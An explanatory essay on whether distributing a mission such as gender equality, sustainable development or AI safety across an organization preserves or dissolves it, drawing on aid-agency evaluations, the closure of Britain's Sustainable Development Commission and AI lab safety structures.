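# Does distributing a safety mission across an organization preserve it or dissolve it?

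## What it means to distribute a safety mission

Many organizations have a mission besides their main business. An aid agency that finances roads also promises to treat women and men equally, and a company that sells software promises that the software will be safe. There are two basic ways to staff such a mission. The organization can set up a specialist unit that works only on that mission and has its own head and budget, or it can make the mission part of every department's ordinary work, which is called mainstreaming.

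Distributing a mission means moving tasks or people from a specialist unit to teams that have other main goals. Organizations often start with such a unit, then close or shrink it, and management announces that the mission is now everyone's job. Aid agencies did this with gender equality, and the British government did it with sustainable development. AI companies have begun to do it with safety (OpenAI, for one, has reorganized its safety teams several times since 2023). Distribution may bring expertise to the people who make the important decisions, or the work may stop while the organization continues to promise it publicly.

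### Where mainstreaming came from

According to Charlesworth (2005) in *Not Waving but Drowning*, educators in the 1970s used the word "mainstreaming" for teaching children with and without disabilities in the same classrooms. Aid agencies adopted it for a different reason. During the UN Decade for Women (1976–1985), the aid agencies of the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries opened bureaux for "women in development" (WID), and the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) followed. *Mainstreaming Gender in Global Governance* (Hafner-Burton and Pollack, 2002) reports that this led to narrow projects, largely on maternal and child health, while the vast majority of the agencies' projects carried on as before. Early assessments at UNDP found that fewer than 16 percent of the projects that affected women involved them in implementation.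 By the end of the decade, advocates wanted to get out of the "WID ghetto".

The original case for mainstreaming was therefore about power. A women's bureau has little money and sits far from the departments that decide on farm credit or dams. It can run its own small projects well without changing the large ones. Charlesworth accepts this but warns that in general programmes, women's concerns can lose out to issues that officials consider more important. She thinks this is what happened, and that mainstreaming "effectively drowned out" the cause. Her view is consistent with the "almost universally negative" reviews that Milward, Mukhopadhyay and Wong (2015) surveyed in *Gender Mainstreaming Critiques*.

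Some evidence supports the backwater argument. In 2015, Sweden's National Audit Office examined whether the government's gender equality initiatives had lasting results. According to the OECD's *Institutional accountability*, one difficulty was that the initiatives often ran separately from the agencies' ordinary operations. Results were more likely to last when agencies had built them into their ordinary systems. This finding concerns how long results last, not whether agencies still need specialists to produce them.

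### What the founding texts asked for

The UN's 1985 women's conference in Nairobi called for women's participation in "mainstream programs and projects". Ten years later, the Beijing conference asked governments, in one policy area after another, to analyse how decisions would affect women and men before making them. Most later policies take their definition of mainstreaming from *Agreed conclusions 1997/2* (1997), which the UN's Economic and Social Council adopted that July. The Council defines mainstreaming a gender perspective as assessing what any planned law, policy or programme would mean for women and for men. The assessment should shape a programme from design through to evaluation, and the ultimate goal is equality.

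The founders wanted a strong specialist centre as well as a general duty. The Council said that mainstreaming does not "substitute for gender units or focal points", a focal point being a staff member who looks after the subject within a department. It called the location, seniority and resources of these specialists crucial, and asked for binding directives in place of discretionary guidelines. A month earlier, the Secretary-General had told the Council much the same in the United Nations' *Mainstreaming the gender perspective into all policies and programmes* (1997), which described mainstreaming and projects aimed at women as complementary strategies. The United Nations' draft for the Beijing conference placed a central unit inside each government, at the highest possible level and under a cabinet minister, mainly to support mainstreaming across the rest of government.

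Razavi and Miller (1995), in *Gender Mainstreaming*, studied UNDP, the World Bank and the International Labour Organization, and warned a month before the Beijing conference against using the strategy "as a cover to avoid committing resources". Hannan (2011), in an essay with the same title, reports that some actors did so, falsely claiming that mainstreaming required the removal of dedicated attention and money, and using it as an excuse to dismantle existing mechanisms and funds. She names no agency, so it is unclear how common the practice was, but the 1997 text expressly rules out closing a specialist unit in the name of mainstreaming.

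### Four arrangements, and a change of boss

Tarnbrook, an invented AI company, has 1,000 employees, 40 of whom are safety specialists. Two weeks before the release of a new model, one of the 40 finds that it gives usable help with breaking into hospital computers. What happens next depends a good deal on where in the company she works.

Suppose the 40 form a separate unit with authority, whose head reports to the chief executive and can hold up a release. The specialist tells the unit's head about the problem, the head refuses to sign, and the product side must either fix the model or persuade the chief executive to overrule the head. The drawback is the one advocates saw in the women's bureaux. A unit that first sees the model two weeks before release can block the release but has little chance to shape the model, and engineers may come to think of safety as somebody else's job.

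Under hub-and-spoke, 30 of the specialists work inside product teams and ten stay in a central unit, which sets standards and keeps a reporting line to the 30. Our specialist probably finds the problem earlier because she sits in the team's meetings, and she can call someone outside the team. How much that call helps depends on the hub's powers. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) describes organizations whose group-wide AI charters served as references, with no means of enforcement, and whose central teams offered templates and training that nobody had to use. It also reports that teams were more likely to use safety resources built into the software platforms they already worked with, which is a point in favour of the spokes.

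Without the hub, all 40 are embedded specialists, experts who work in a product team and report to its manager. The specialist finds the flaw just as early and tells her manager, whose targets include the release date. If he decides to ship, nobody else at Tarnbrook needs to hear about the flaw, and no one is in a position to notice that a colleague two teams away found the same one in the spring. When she leaves, he can fill her post with another engineer.

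The last arrangement is a general duty with no specialists. Every engineer's job description mentions safety, and there is a training course and a checklist. The flaw may not be found before release, because no one is assigned to look for it. Some governments treat gender equality this way in parts of their aid programmes. The OECD's *An institution that delivers for gender equality* notes that they have written it into the duties of many or all staff in their country offices, without naming a single responsible person. The OECD still recommends dedicated staff, but it acknowledges that the effect of different structures on results needs more evaluation, so confident claims that one structure is best deserve some suspicion.

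Relocation fits none of these four. Tarnbrook keeps its 40 specialists together, with the same head and budget, but moves the unit from the chief executive to the vice-president for products. The headcount doesn't change, but the head of safety now reports to the person whose releases she may have to stop.

### Three tests

Capacity is the experts, seniority, time, money and shared knowledge available for the mission. To assess it, one would count the specialists before and after a reorganization, note their grades and look for a budget line. Time is easy to overlook. The Secretary-General's report found that UN staff who handled gender issues alongside other duties, or from a junior post, often had little chance to shape policy. Distribution can also take up the time of the remaining specialists. Razavi and Miller observed that training everyone else, writing guidelines and monitoring tended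 to crowd out research and policy development, because it all drew on the same small budget.

Capacity also becomes harder to measure once it is spread across an organization. A separate unit has a budget that anyone with access to the accounts can read. In 1997 the UN's budget codes did not show how much money benefited women as opposed to men, so nobody could check whether mainstreaming had moved any resources. Counting projects did not solve the problem. Hafner-Burton and Pollack report the complaint that agencies tended to count any programme that even mentioned women. The same problem arises when a company says that hundreds of its engineers now work on safety, since the number depends on what the company counts as safety work.

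Accountability exists where a named person or body must answer for results that others can check. The signs are an identifiable owner, published results, and some consequence when the results are bad. Giving everyone a duty does not by itself create accountability. The 1997 text placed responsibility on the whole UN system and also "at the highest levels". The Council wanted agency heads to use performance indicators to hold senior managers to account. Years later, Hannan found this accountability missing. Even where agencies had gender policies, action was not always mandatory, and staff who ignored the policies faced no sanction.

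Independent voice is the ability to object, escalate or publish without the consent of those under assessment. Whether a specialist has it depends on who sets her pay and writes her performance review, who can overrule her objections, whether overruling her leaves a written record, and whether she can reach the board without going through her manager. The gender texts offer little guidance on this. The Council listed five duties for gender units: support for policy, advice to staff, tools, information, and help with monitoring. None of these includes the power to stop a programme. That may be tolerable when the mission is mostly to improve other people's projects, but a safety mission sometimes requires stopping them.

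An organization can pass one test and fail another. Tarnbrook's relocated unit has all the capacity it had before and much less independence.

### Decoupling

A mission can fail all three tests while every document about it stays in place. The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) give the standard account of how this happens in *Formal Structure as Myth and Ceremony*. They argue that schools, hospitals and public agencies survive less by being efficient than by looking the way society expects them to, and that adopting the expected departments and procedures brings them money and trust. Meyer and Rowan list safety departments among the units that organizations value by outside standards, "whether or not these units contribute measurably to the production of outputs".

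The expected structure can get in the way of daily work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and following them costs money. Managers could inspect closely and force structure and work to match, but close inspection would mainly document the mismatch. So they let inspection become ceremonial. Goals become vague, data on results disappear, and colleagues settle matters informally. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling, in which the organization keeps a formal policy for outsiders while daily work goes on unchanged. In their example, hospitals treat patients and try to ignore information on cure rates. Nobody has to lie, because people inside and outside the organization assume good faith and politely avoid looking closely.

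An organization that declares safety "everyone's job" can easily decouple the declaration from its actual work, because the declaration is easy to make and creates no office to inspect. A separate unit can be decoupled too. A safety department with an impressive title and no say over releases closely resembles the ceremonial unit that Meyer and Rowan had in mind. In their account, decoupling is harder when outsiders can judge the product, as customers and governments can with a car but cannot, in the same way, with a school graduate. Outsiders can judge some AI safety work but not all of it. Anyone can see a chatbot give an abusive answer, but the results of a test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon go into a report that outsiders may never read.

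Policy evaporation looks similar from outside but has a different cause. A stated commitment fades between the policy document and the work done, which can happen even if no one benefits from the gap. For example, a middle manager may have no time, the training may be too general, or the checklist may go unread. *Has Gender Mainstreaming Failed?* (2005) divides mainstreaming into four stages: an organization takes up the vocabulary, adopts a policy, puts it into practice, and evaluates the practice. Either process can leave an organization stuck after adopting a policy. How management treats evaluation is a fair sign of which process is at work, since people who have merely lost track of a policy have no particular reason to avoid an evaluation.

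### Safety work inside an AI lab

The risk a lab takes in distributing safety work depends on which work it distributes. Some safety work goes better close to the engineers who build the models, but other work needs people who do not depend on those engineers or their managers.

Product safeguards are the filters, refusals and account monitoring that keep users from misusing a model. They belong close to the product because it changes weekly, each change can break a filter, and the people who own the code are the ones who can repair it. Incident response also belongs there at first, because when a model does damage, someone must read the logs and switch things off within hours. People outside the team that built the system should run the later inquiry, because otherwise the team would be judging itself.

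Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could give real help with, say, a cyberattack or a biological weapon. To run them well, testers need to work closely with the model's developers, have access to versions without safeguards, and know how to draw out what the model can do. But deciding what a bad result means requires independence from the product team. An embedded tester whose bonus depends on the release has a reason to stop testing early, even if she never fakes a number. Alignment research, the study of how to make models pursue the aims their developers intend, needs the lab's models and computing power. It also needs protection from product deadlines, since a manager in charge of both will usually put a launch in two months ahead of a research project that may take two years.

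The launch decision calls for the most independence, but a lab may have been using a model internally for months before releasing it to the public. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that a team of the company's own technical and governance staff supervise this internal use, and that a board, preferably of outside experts, oversee the team. The rationale is that outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest and will be more willing to open an inquiry. But the company would still appoint them, so their independence would depend heavily on whether it could also dismiss them.

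An assessor can work closely with a lab's staff without depending on its managers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that outside assessors should have access like that of an employee, because nobody can judge the risks of a lab's internal AI use without it. Pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI suggested that such reviews are feasible and useful, although the pilots left out some safety-critical parts of internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since said that the company is "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Such an assessor can see what an embedded specialist sees, and her pay need not depend on the manager whose work she assesses.

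## Gender specialists in aid agencies and at Oxfam

The largest body of evidence on distributed missions comes from aid agencies. After the Beijing conference of 1995, nearly every large donor adopted gender mainstreaming, and over the next fifteen years evaluators repeatedly studied the results and mostly judged them poor. But the donors kept poor records, so we know much more about what happened to the specialists than about what happened to the women the policy was meant to help.

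### Twenty-six evaluations of eighteen organizations

*Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (Risby and Todd 2011), a working paper for the African Development Bank's evaluation department, gives the fullest account. Risby and Todd searched the OECD's evaluation database and the donors' own publications, collected about 100 evaluations from 1990 to 2010, and kept 26. Each of these dealt specifically with gender or women and covered more than one project. They excluded studies of education, health or farming programmes, which covered gender in too little depth, and managers' reviews of their own work, which they thought were not independent enough. The paper does not cover the Bank's own gender work because the Bank had never evaluated it.

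The 26 evaluations cover only 18 organizations because some agencies appear more than once. The World Bank and Norad, Norway's aid agency, account for three each. Risby and Todd did not formally grade the quality of the evaluations. They had hoped to report what mainstreaming achieved in the countries that received aid, but most of the organizations had no system for recording such results. They cut back this part, so their evidence is mainly about the agencies themselves.

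All 26 evaluations discussed leadership and judged it weak or, at best, variable. Senior managers had strongly promoted gender equality around the time of the Beijing conference but lost interest by the end of the 1990s. Sixteen evaluations attributed this partly to competition from other priorities, and one summarized the mood among staff as "When you have 50 priorities, you have none." The competing priorities included the Millennium Development Goals (the UN's poverty targets for 2015), corruption and climate change, and agencies were expected to mainstream several of these too.

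Twenty of the 26 stressed incentives, and none found an agency with a full set of them. At UNICEF, the UN children's agency, evaluators interviewed 94 people who were not gender focal points, and two of them had gender equality among their key assignments. Staff at the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, mentioned gender in their performance reports, but they used stock phrases from the policy so often that nobody could tell who had the skills. The World Bank designed an elaborate accountability system in its 2001 gender strategy, but nine years later its evaluators found that the Bank had never put it into operation.

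Agencies wrote many action plans, manuals and checklists, used them for a while after each new policy, and then stopped. Evaluators of the British aid ministry, the Department for International Development (DFID), called its gender manual "an excellent resource document", but the staff they interviewed were unfamiliar with it. Norad's evaluators could not find the agency's gender action plan in its archive. A former adviser had to tell them about it, and they concluded that it had "died a quiet death". Training courses were often too general to be useful, and senior staff tended not to attend. One exception was a five-day course that the European Commission ran for project managers in Madagascar in 2000. The organizers first studied what the participants needed, adapted the material to the country, and returned two years later to give follow-up training.

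The African Development Bank's evaluators reported in *Mainstreaming Gender Equality* (2011), a short summary of the same study, that no development organization had fully succeeded. They also warned that a subject made everyone's responsibility "becomes the responsibility of none".

### Fewer specialists, in weaker posts

The evidence on capacity is firmer than the rest because posts are easier to count than results. Risby and Todd cite evaluations of eight agencies that closed gender departments, cut specialist posts or left them empty, or relied on a few junior or part-time staff. The Asian Development Bank's policy provided for four gender specialists at headquarters, but from 2005 to 2008 it had two because reorganizations had left the other posts unfilled. Those two trained far fewer colleagues than the policy had assumed. WFP disbanded its gender unit, which many staff took as a "dramatic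 signal of decreased importance". Norad set up a network of gender focal points in its regional departments in the late 1990s, but by 2004 the network had "disintegrated" because it lacked status, a mandate and support from managers.

The evaluators could not say whether the World Bank had kept enough gender specialists. The Bank's gender group estimated that the equivalent of 64 full-time staff, or about 0.6 percent of the workforce, worked on gender in the 2006 fiscal year. But in May 2009 the Bank formally listed 16 people as gender staff, compared with 267 for the environment. Most of the gap between 64 and 16 presumably consists of people who worked on gender part of the time. The Bank's regional coordinators said in interviews that this time was shrinking as they took on other duties.

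Several agencies hired consultants to do what their own staff no longer could. This was flexible and possibly cheaper, but the consultants took what they had learned with them when they left. They also had little influence, because permanent staff saw them as outsiders.

Britain's aid ministry relied on social development advisers instead of gender specialists. These advisers were generalists who dealt with gender alongside poverty and other social questions. *DFID's Experience of Gender Mainstreaming* (Watkins 2004) reports that their number grew from 25 in 1996 to around 75 in 2004, which by headcount would make this one of the best-staffed gender programmes in the field. But the ministry ended its gender training in 1997, just as it was recruiting, and its attempt to work gender into all its other courses failed. When evaluators later visited or studied three of its larger country offices,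 no one there could recall having had any gender training. The advisers worked mostly on poverty reduction, which was the leadership's priority, and the ministry contracted out many gender tasks. Every employee was in principle responsible for gender, but the evaluators wrote that "diffused responsibility all too easily equates to no responsibility", since nobody at the ministry had to answer for the results.

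Specialists can fail in the opposite way. In 2002, evaluators of Sida, the Swedish aid agency, found gender focal points who knew the subject well, but their embassy colleagues considered gender the focal point's job and did nothing about it themselves. A second evaluation in 2010 found much the same, except that the focal points were now overloaded with other duties.

*Lessons from Evaluations of Women and Gender Equality in Development Cooperation* (Aasen, 2006), a review for Norad, describes two rival views inside the agencies. Some people thought that mainstreaming needed a strong investment in gender staff. Others feared that if the gender staff were strong, programme managers would leave the subject to them, and this fear was partly behind the cuts. Aasen reports that agencies often shrank the offices and networks they had built before 1995 because they had adopted mainstreaming, and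 not only because money was short. Yet the World Bank's evaluators found that attention to gender faded when responsibility moved down to operational staff. Aasen concludes that the work has to happen in the field, but that a strong central unit must oversee it because field staff have too many other demands on them. The Swedish evidence supports the fear that colleagues leave gender to the specialists, but it does not support cutting specialists, since the colleagues of an overworked or absent specialist did not take over her work.

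### How a policy evaporates

Risby and Todd's examples of policy evaporation come from different agencies, but put in order they show how a policy can evaporate without anyone deciding to drop it.

The process begins with a policy that requires a great deal but makes nobody responsible for doing it. European Commission staff knew that documents had to mention gender as a "cross-cutting issue", but they were not encouraged to go further. A project officer planning an irrigation scheme, for example, can satisfy the policy with one paragraph.

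When staff design a project, they are supposed to carry out a gender analysis to establish who farms the land, who controls the income and whose working day will get longer. In 22 of the 26 evaluations, this analysis was too weak or irregular to affect the projects. Canada's aid agency had made it compulsory, but only about one in ten of its projects complied. Evaluators found no gender analysis in 23 percent of the projects and one that fell short of the policy's requirements in another 67 percent. Where staff did the analysis, they did not always act on it. Norad required a gender component in all its studies of private business in poor countries in 2001 and 2002, but the studies usually mentioned gender in describing the problem and not in the proposed activities.

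Some agencies screen projects for their effects on women before approving them. At the Dutch foreign ministry, which also screened proposals against other policies, most staff treated the test as "an administrative ritual" to get a project approved. Attention to women tended to disappear after approval because nobody applied the test again.

During implementation, the work passes to people with other targets. Trainers on a Swedish-funded roads programme in Kenya said that some district engineers found the sessions on gender "a real eye-opener". But the trainers did not expect the engineers to champion the subject, because their superiors would judge them on the quality of the roads. Many Asian Development Bank projects also lacked an adequate budget for training staff or changing attitudes, although their objectives depended on both.

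The last losses come in reporting. The Asian Development Bank's project performance reports had no section for gender, so they did not record whether there was progress. Evaluators were often no more attentive. When Norad (2005) reviewed 63 of its evaluations from 1997 to 2004, 36 received the lowest possible score for reflecting a gender perspective in their design. With no results to show, staff have less reason to take gender seriously in the next project.

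Inattention alone does not easily explain the record of some agencies. Evaluators told the World Bank in 1995, 2005 and 2010, in almost identical terms, that it lacked accountability and incentives for its gender policy. Norad and Sida also received similar findings from successive evaluations. Managers responded with renewed commitments and new action plans, but left the incentives largely as they were. Risby and Todd could not establish whether resistance or weak evaluation systems explained the poor response to findings about money. But managers who have received the same diagnosis three times know about the problem, so their failure to fix it starts to look like decoupling rather than evaporation.

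### Ten years at UNDP

UNDP is the best single case because its evaluators tracked its funding, posts and announcements on gender over a decade. UNDP's executive board requested the evaluation, and UNDP (2006) published the findings. Nafis Sadik, a former head of the UN's population fund, led the team of outside consultants, which visited 14 countries and surveyed all 166 of UNDP's country offices, 98 of which replied.

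In 1996, the year after the Beijing conference on women, UNDP's head announced that 10 percent of the global programme budget would go to gender mainstreaming and the advancement of women. The regional bureaux agreed to spend 20 percent of their budgets the same way, and UNDP opened a global gender programme with $7.7 million for 1996–2000. But UNDP set up no mechanism to track the percentages. When the evaluators asked about them in 2005, staff were often unsure what the rule had been and whether it still applied.

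UNDP's retreat from gender work began as a cost-cutting exercise. In 1998, the advancement of women was one of its five focus areas. Its business plan for 2000–2003 dropped gender as a separate area and made it a theme in all the others, a plain case of mainstreaming. In the plan, UNDP also promised to avoid duplicating other agencies' work, and twice used gender as the example because the UN already had a small women's fund, UNIFEM. The global gender programme for 2000–2004 received $1.5 million, a fifth of the earlier amount.

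In 2001 UNDP's Administrator assured staff that gender equality remained "a core commitment". He appointed UNIFEM's director, Noeleen Heyzer, as UNDP's champion on gender "in her personal capacity", and added that UNDP was not abdicating its own responsibility. He did not explain how she would do this work inside UNDP while running another organization. The evaluators thought that such decisions had encouraged the belief that UNIFEM could do UNDP's mainstreaming for it. They rejected this belief because UNIFEM could act as a watchdog, advocate and innovator, but had neither the scale nor the capacity to change UNDP's programmes from outside.

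UNDP kept a gender unit throughout but moved it around. A restructuring in 2000 put the unit in the poverty group, so colleagues in energy or crisis recovery could conclude that gender was not their concern. From 2004 the unit reported to the director of the policy bureau, which restored its wider remit on paper. By early 2005 it had five members: a senior adviser, a junior programme officer, two people who looked after donor funds, and a part-time secretary. Below them were six regional advisers, one of whom covered 23 countries from South Africa. The advisers were busy and well regarded but had no authority over the country offices they advised.

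In the country offices the work fell to gender focal points, many of them junior staff on temporary contracts with no job description for the role. One was a UN volunteer, and another did her gender work outside office hours. A third said her section head proclaimed the importance of gender mainstreaming in the office but warned her "not to spend too much time on gender". She lacked an independent voice as well as capacity, since she could hardly object to a project when the person who set her tasks wanted her to limit her time on gender.

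The exceptions nearly all involved senior people or protected time. In India, a senior programme manager and the office's deputy head had both served as focal points, and their colleagues took the subject seriously. Senegal's deputy head had also served as a focal point. In 1997 the El Salvador office had a single focal point, with a fifth of her time for mainstreaming, but it later built a small unit with two full-time professionals and clear duties. These offices all kept the general duty and backed it with someone who was difficult to ignore.

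The evaluators could not tell where in UNDP accountability for gender mainstreaming lay. The heads of country offices did not have to answer for it, and UNDP had failed to act on earlier assessments that found similar faults. The evaluators recommended a gender office within the Administrator's own office, specialists for every field of work, and a senior specialist in each country office. They wanted the central office to last at least until mainstreaming had demonstrable results and had become normal practice. In effect, they proposed a hub-and-spoke arrangement with a much stronger central office than UNDP had ever had.

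The team could judge how much attention UNDP gave to gender but not how the lost money and posts affected anyone outside the organization. This serious gap in the evidence arose because UNDP's gender policies had no clear targets or deadlines and the team spent only four to seven days in each country.

### What the evaluations leave open

The same gap appears throughout the literature. Brouwers (2013), in *Revisiting gender mainstreaming in international development*, compared evaluations of official donors and found none that was positive about the policy. She also criticized the evaluators for being so preoccupied with the strategy that they failed to examine its results for women. Norad's *Evaluation of the Strategy for Women and Gender Equality in Development Cooperation* (2005), for example, dealt mainly with how the foreign ministry, Norad and three embassies had organized the work.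 Brouwers would abandon mainstreaming, which she calls an illusion, and work directly on concrete problems such as violence and discrimination. That is a reasonable response to twenty years of disappointment, but evaluations that did not measure results cannot show that mainstreaming would have failed if properly carried out.

The apparent evaporation of gender policy may partly reflect poor records. In his 2004 preparatory work for the British evaluation, Watkins called the evidence on evaporation "inconclusive". He found less evidence, and of lower quality, as he moved from plans to actual projects. An audit of the British programme in Malawi suggested one reason, that good work on gender in the field often went unrecorded. Aasen reports that Norad's evaluators also found substantial under-reporting. Someone who reads only the files could therefore conclude that a policy has faded even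 where staff are still carrying it out.

The ministry's spending figures are also inconclusive. British staff marked each commitment that had gender equality as a main or significant aim. In Africa, the marked share of new commitments rose from 10 percent in 1995–96 to 26 percent in 2000–01, then fell to 16 percent by 2003–04. In Asia, the marked share of actual spending rose from 5 to 39 to 41 percent over the same years. But the marks are weak evidence because they recorded intentions and country offices applied them inconsistently. Similar grants to the budgets of Uganda and Ethiopia received different marks, and over 80 percent of the ministry's budget support had no gender mark.

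The full British evaluation, published two years after Watkins's paper, reached firmer conclusions. The evaluators found evaporation in some country and regional plans, including their background analyses, and judged the staffing inadequate for broad mainstreaming. These findings remove some of the doubt about the ministry as an organization, but they don't show how much good work in the field went unrecorded in the files.

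We also don't know whether specialist units would have done better, because almost all the donors adopted mainstreaming at about the same time, leaving no comparable group that kept the old model. The specialist units had a poor record too. Risby and Todd quote a 1981 study of the women's office at USAID, the American aid agency. The office had never had more than about a million dollars a year for its programme, and it depended for its data on field missions "for whom paper compliance is a developed art". In the late 1980s the Dutch posted specialists on women to their embassies and wrote plans for each country, but evaluators found in 1991 that embassy staff knew the plans and did not use them. The large departments were already indifferent when the work was distributed, and distributing it removed some of the few people who were paid to work against that indifference.

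The remedies are equally uncertain. Evaluators repeatedly recommended that agencies tie pay, promotion and sanctions to performance on gender. Risby and Todd agree that the lack of such systems held back results, but they call the discussion of what the systems would achieve "almost entirely hypothetical", because hardly any agency had built one. They advise caution until one does. The alternatives they suggest include concentrating on education and health, where gender work had made some progress, and returning to projects for women with a sharper analysis of who holds power. Either would mean accepting that gender would not become everyone's responsibility soon.

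### Australia and the Asian Development Bank

Two donors came closer than the rest to holding managers accountable for the policy. AusAID, the Australian agency, introduced a gender action plan in 2001 but used it unevenly for years. In 2008 it made monitoring and annual reviews of such plans compulsory and made senior and middle managers directly responsible for results. It also went from one gender specialist to six, including one at director level. Risby and Todd considered AusAID the only donor to have linked accountability, resources and procedures in this way. However, much of their evidence came from the agency's own annual performance report, and AusAID said its gender equality reporting would continue to cover inputs and processes for the time being. The case is an encouraging example of what an agency can set up, but it provides little evidence of the results.

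The Asian Development Bank built its checks into individual projects. Staff write a gender action plan while they design a project, setting out activities and targets to compare with the results later. Evaluations in 2009 and 2010 found that these plans often became less effective after the design stage, because the bank had not made clear who was accountable for carrying them out. Designers also tended to assume that the government departments running a project were willing and able to do the gender work, when often they were neither.

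Where the plans worked, specialists were usually involved. The bank's monitoring of gender improved only in projects where gender advisers had helped to set up the monitoring system. The bank had also hired national gender specialists in six countries, including Bangladesh, Nepal and Vietnam. Bank staff and governments agreed that these experts were valuable, but the bank paid them from temporary funds rather than its permanent budget and might have had to let them go when the money ran out. These findings are some of the best evidence in the literature that procedures do not replace experts.

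The Asian Development Bank now rates gender results when a project ends, which closes part of the gap that its evaluators described in 2009. A manager who expects the rating has a reason to keep following the gender plan after the project is approved. But any such rating measures a project against what its designers promised. If the designers of a water project promise only that women will make up a third of the people at training sessions, the project can earn a good rating by meeting that target, even if men still decide who gets the water. The bank therefore still needs specialists who can challenge a plan before it is approved, and whose objections can influence the decision.

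### Oxfam GB

Oxfam GB, the British arm of the international aid charity, opened a Gender and Development Unit in 1985, a decade before the Beijing conference, and adopted a gender policy for the whole organization in 1993. The unit lost its separate standing in later reorganizations, and Oxfam came to treat gender as part of the job of programme staff in general.

Nicholas Piálek studied what followed for his 2008 doctorate at Oxford and found a wide gap between Oxfam's strong gender policy and its practice. In his analysis, mainstreaming had turned a change the organization needed to make into a responsibility of individual staff. An employee could sincerely agree that gender was her responsibility and still have no clear idea what to do differently, and no one assigned to tell her.

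Eerdewijk (2014), in *The Micropolitics of Evaporation*, reached a similar conclusion about Dutch development agencies. She examined how the agencies designed two instruments, targets for gender and assessments of how projects would affect it, and how staff used them. In practice the idea of gender narrowed and lost much of its content, and she argues that this was possible because the agencies had made change "an individual affair rather than institutional affair". If officers each decide for themselves what the policy requires, they can follow the rules and still will often choose the easiest reading, which is to count the women who attend.

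These two studies weaken the most comfortable explanation for evaporation, that staff did not care. Almost every evaluation found individual enthusiasts, and their goodwill helped. But Aasen notes that work that depends on enthusiasts is vulnerable to cutbacks and easily pushed aside when a new priority arrives. It is also vulnerable when an enthusiast changes jobs.

### UN Women

In 2010 the UN's member states returned to a central body for women's equality by merging UNIFEM and three smaller UN offices into UN Women, headed by an under-secretary-general. The UN kept its policy of mainstreaming, and its other agencies kept their duties. But the General Assembly had evidently concluded that a general duty, with several small offices to promote it, was not enough.

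A central body has the visibility and seniority that UNDP's five-person unit lacked. But it does not remove the difficulty that UNDP's evaluators saw in relying on UNIFEM, because an outside agency can press, advise and criticize UNDP but cannot redesign its projects. Each agency still needs its own specialists to do that, and a budget director can cite the existence of a separate women's agency as a reason to do without them.

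In September 2025, as part of a cost-saving reform called UN80, Secretary-General António Guterres proposed assessing whether to merge UN Women with UNFPA, the UN's population fund, which works mainly on reproductive health. One argument for a merger is that it would reduce duplication, the same reason UNDP gave in 2000 for leaving gender to UNIFEM.

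## Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, closed in 2011

The aid agencies mostly cut specialists inside their own departments. In 2011 the British government instead closed the Sustainable Development Commission, an independent body that advised and checked every department, and said the departments would take on the mission themselves. This case offers a good deal of evidence about independent voice, which the gender evaluations barely cover.

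The mission was sustainable development, usually defined as development that meets present needs without preventing future generations from meeting theirs. For a government, this covers small matters, such as its offices' water use, and large ones, such as whether a housing or transport policy will do lasting damage.

### Adviser and watchdog

The Labour government set up the Sustainable Development Commission in 2000. By the time it closed, it had fewer than 60 staff and cost about £4 million a year. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, describes the Commission's work in its 2010 briefing *Sustainable Development*. The Commission advised ministers and officials on policy. It built departments' own capability through guidance and training, and helped them write the action plans that a 2005 strategy required. As a watchdog, it assessed those plans and published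 a yearly review of how departments ran their buildings and bought goods.

The Commission sat outside the departments, so it could question their figures. Its 2009 review found that the government was meeting its targets for recycling and renewable energy but was behind on carbon emissions from offices, and that some data, including those on waste, were so poor that the trends were misleading. The Commission also raised subjects that ministers might have preferred to avoid. When it published a report on the failings of economic growth in 2009, the Treasury reportedly replied that this "wasn't the kind of advice the UK Government needed", according to The Ecologist's *Jonathon Porritt slams Government decision to scrap crucial watchdog*.

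The Commission could not compel anyone to act. In 2010, eight of 21 departments had out-of-date action plans, and ten had not updated their progress reports. The National Audit Office nevertheless partly credited the Commission's guidance and assessments for a gradual rise in the number of plans.

Labour ministers had already begun to distribute the mission. In 2007 they dropped the government's specific performance agreement on sustainable development and tried to include the subject in all the others. In 2008 they disbanded the ministers' subcommittee on sustainable development, which had seldom met. A review by government economists in 2009 found that no single body ensured that policy appraisals covered the subject. The Commission often complained that nobody clearly led the work, and wanted the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, to take a larger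 part.

### The case for closing it

Caroline Spelman, environment secretary in the new Conservative–Liberal Democrat coalition, announced in July 2010 that the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) would stop funding the Commission the following spring. UK Parliament's *New inquiry* (2010) quotes her reason: "I am not willing simply to delegate this responsibility to an external body." She promised to take a personal lead and to strengthen Defra's capability. She also said that sustainability was already "part of everyday business" across government, which seems inconsistent with the out-of-date plans that the auditors reported the same month.

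Her worry about delegation was reasonable, since Swedish embassy staff had similarly left gender to the focal point. But the departments had never handed their responsibility to the Commission, which advised them and reported on their performance. Closing it therefore gave them no new duty and removed one of the bodies checking whether they fulfilled their existing one.

Closing the Commission saved at most £4 million a year, when the government planned to cut annual spending by £99 billion. *Public Bodies & Sustainable Development* (2011), a briefing from the TUC, Britain's federation of trade unions, argues that the closure was a false economy. It cites an estimate that better management of energy, travel, waste and water saved departments £60–66 million in 2008–09, or at least £15 for every pound spent on the Commission. That ratio credits the Commission with everything the departments'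 own managers achieved, and the TUC was speaking for the staff who lost their jobs. Still, the figures suggest that greener offices saved much more than it cost to monitor them.

### Who took over what

Defra's *Mainstreaming sustainable development* (2011), a seven-page plan published a month before the closure, assigned most of the work to someone.

| Function | Before the closure | The plan of February 2011 |
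|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Defra, with no dedicated ministerial committee since 2008 | The environment secretary, with a seat on the main domestic cabinet committees |
| Policy advice and review | The Commission and Defra | Defra's review of departments' business plans, followed by quarterly questioning from the Minister for Government Policy |
| Buildings and purchasing | Central targets and the Commission's yearly review | New targets under a steering group of ministers |
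| Guidance and training | Mainly the Commission | No named successor |
| Public reporting | Reports by the Commission and Defra | Online data, new indicators from Defra's statisticians, and sustainability reporting under Treasury rules |
| Outside scrutiny | The Commission and a committee of MPs | The same committee of MPs |

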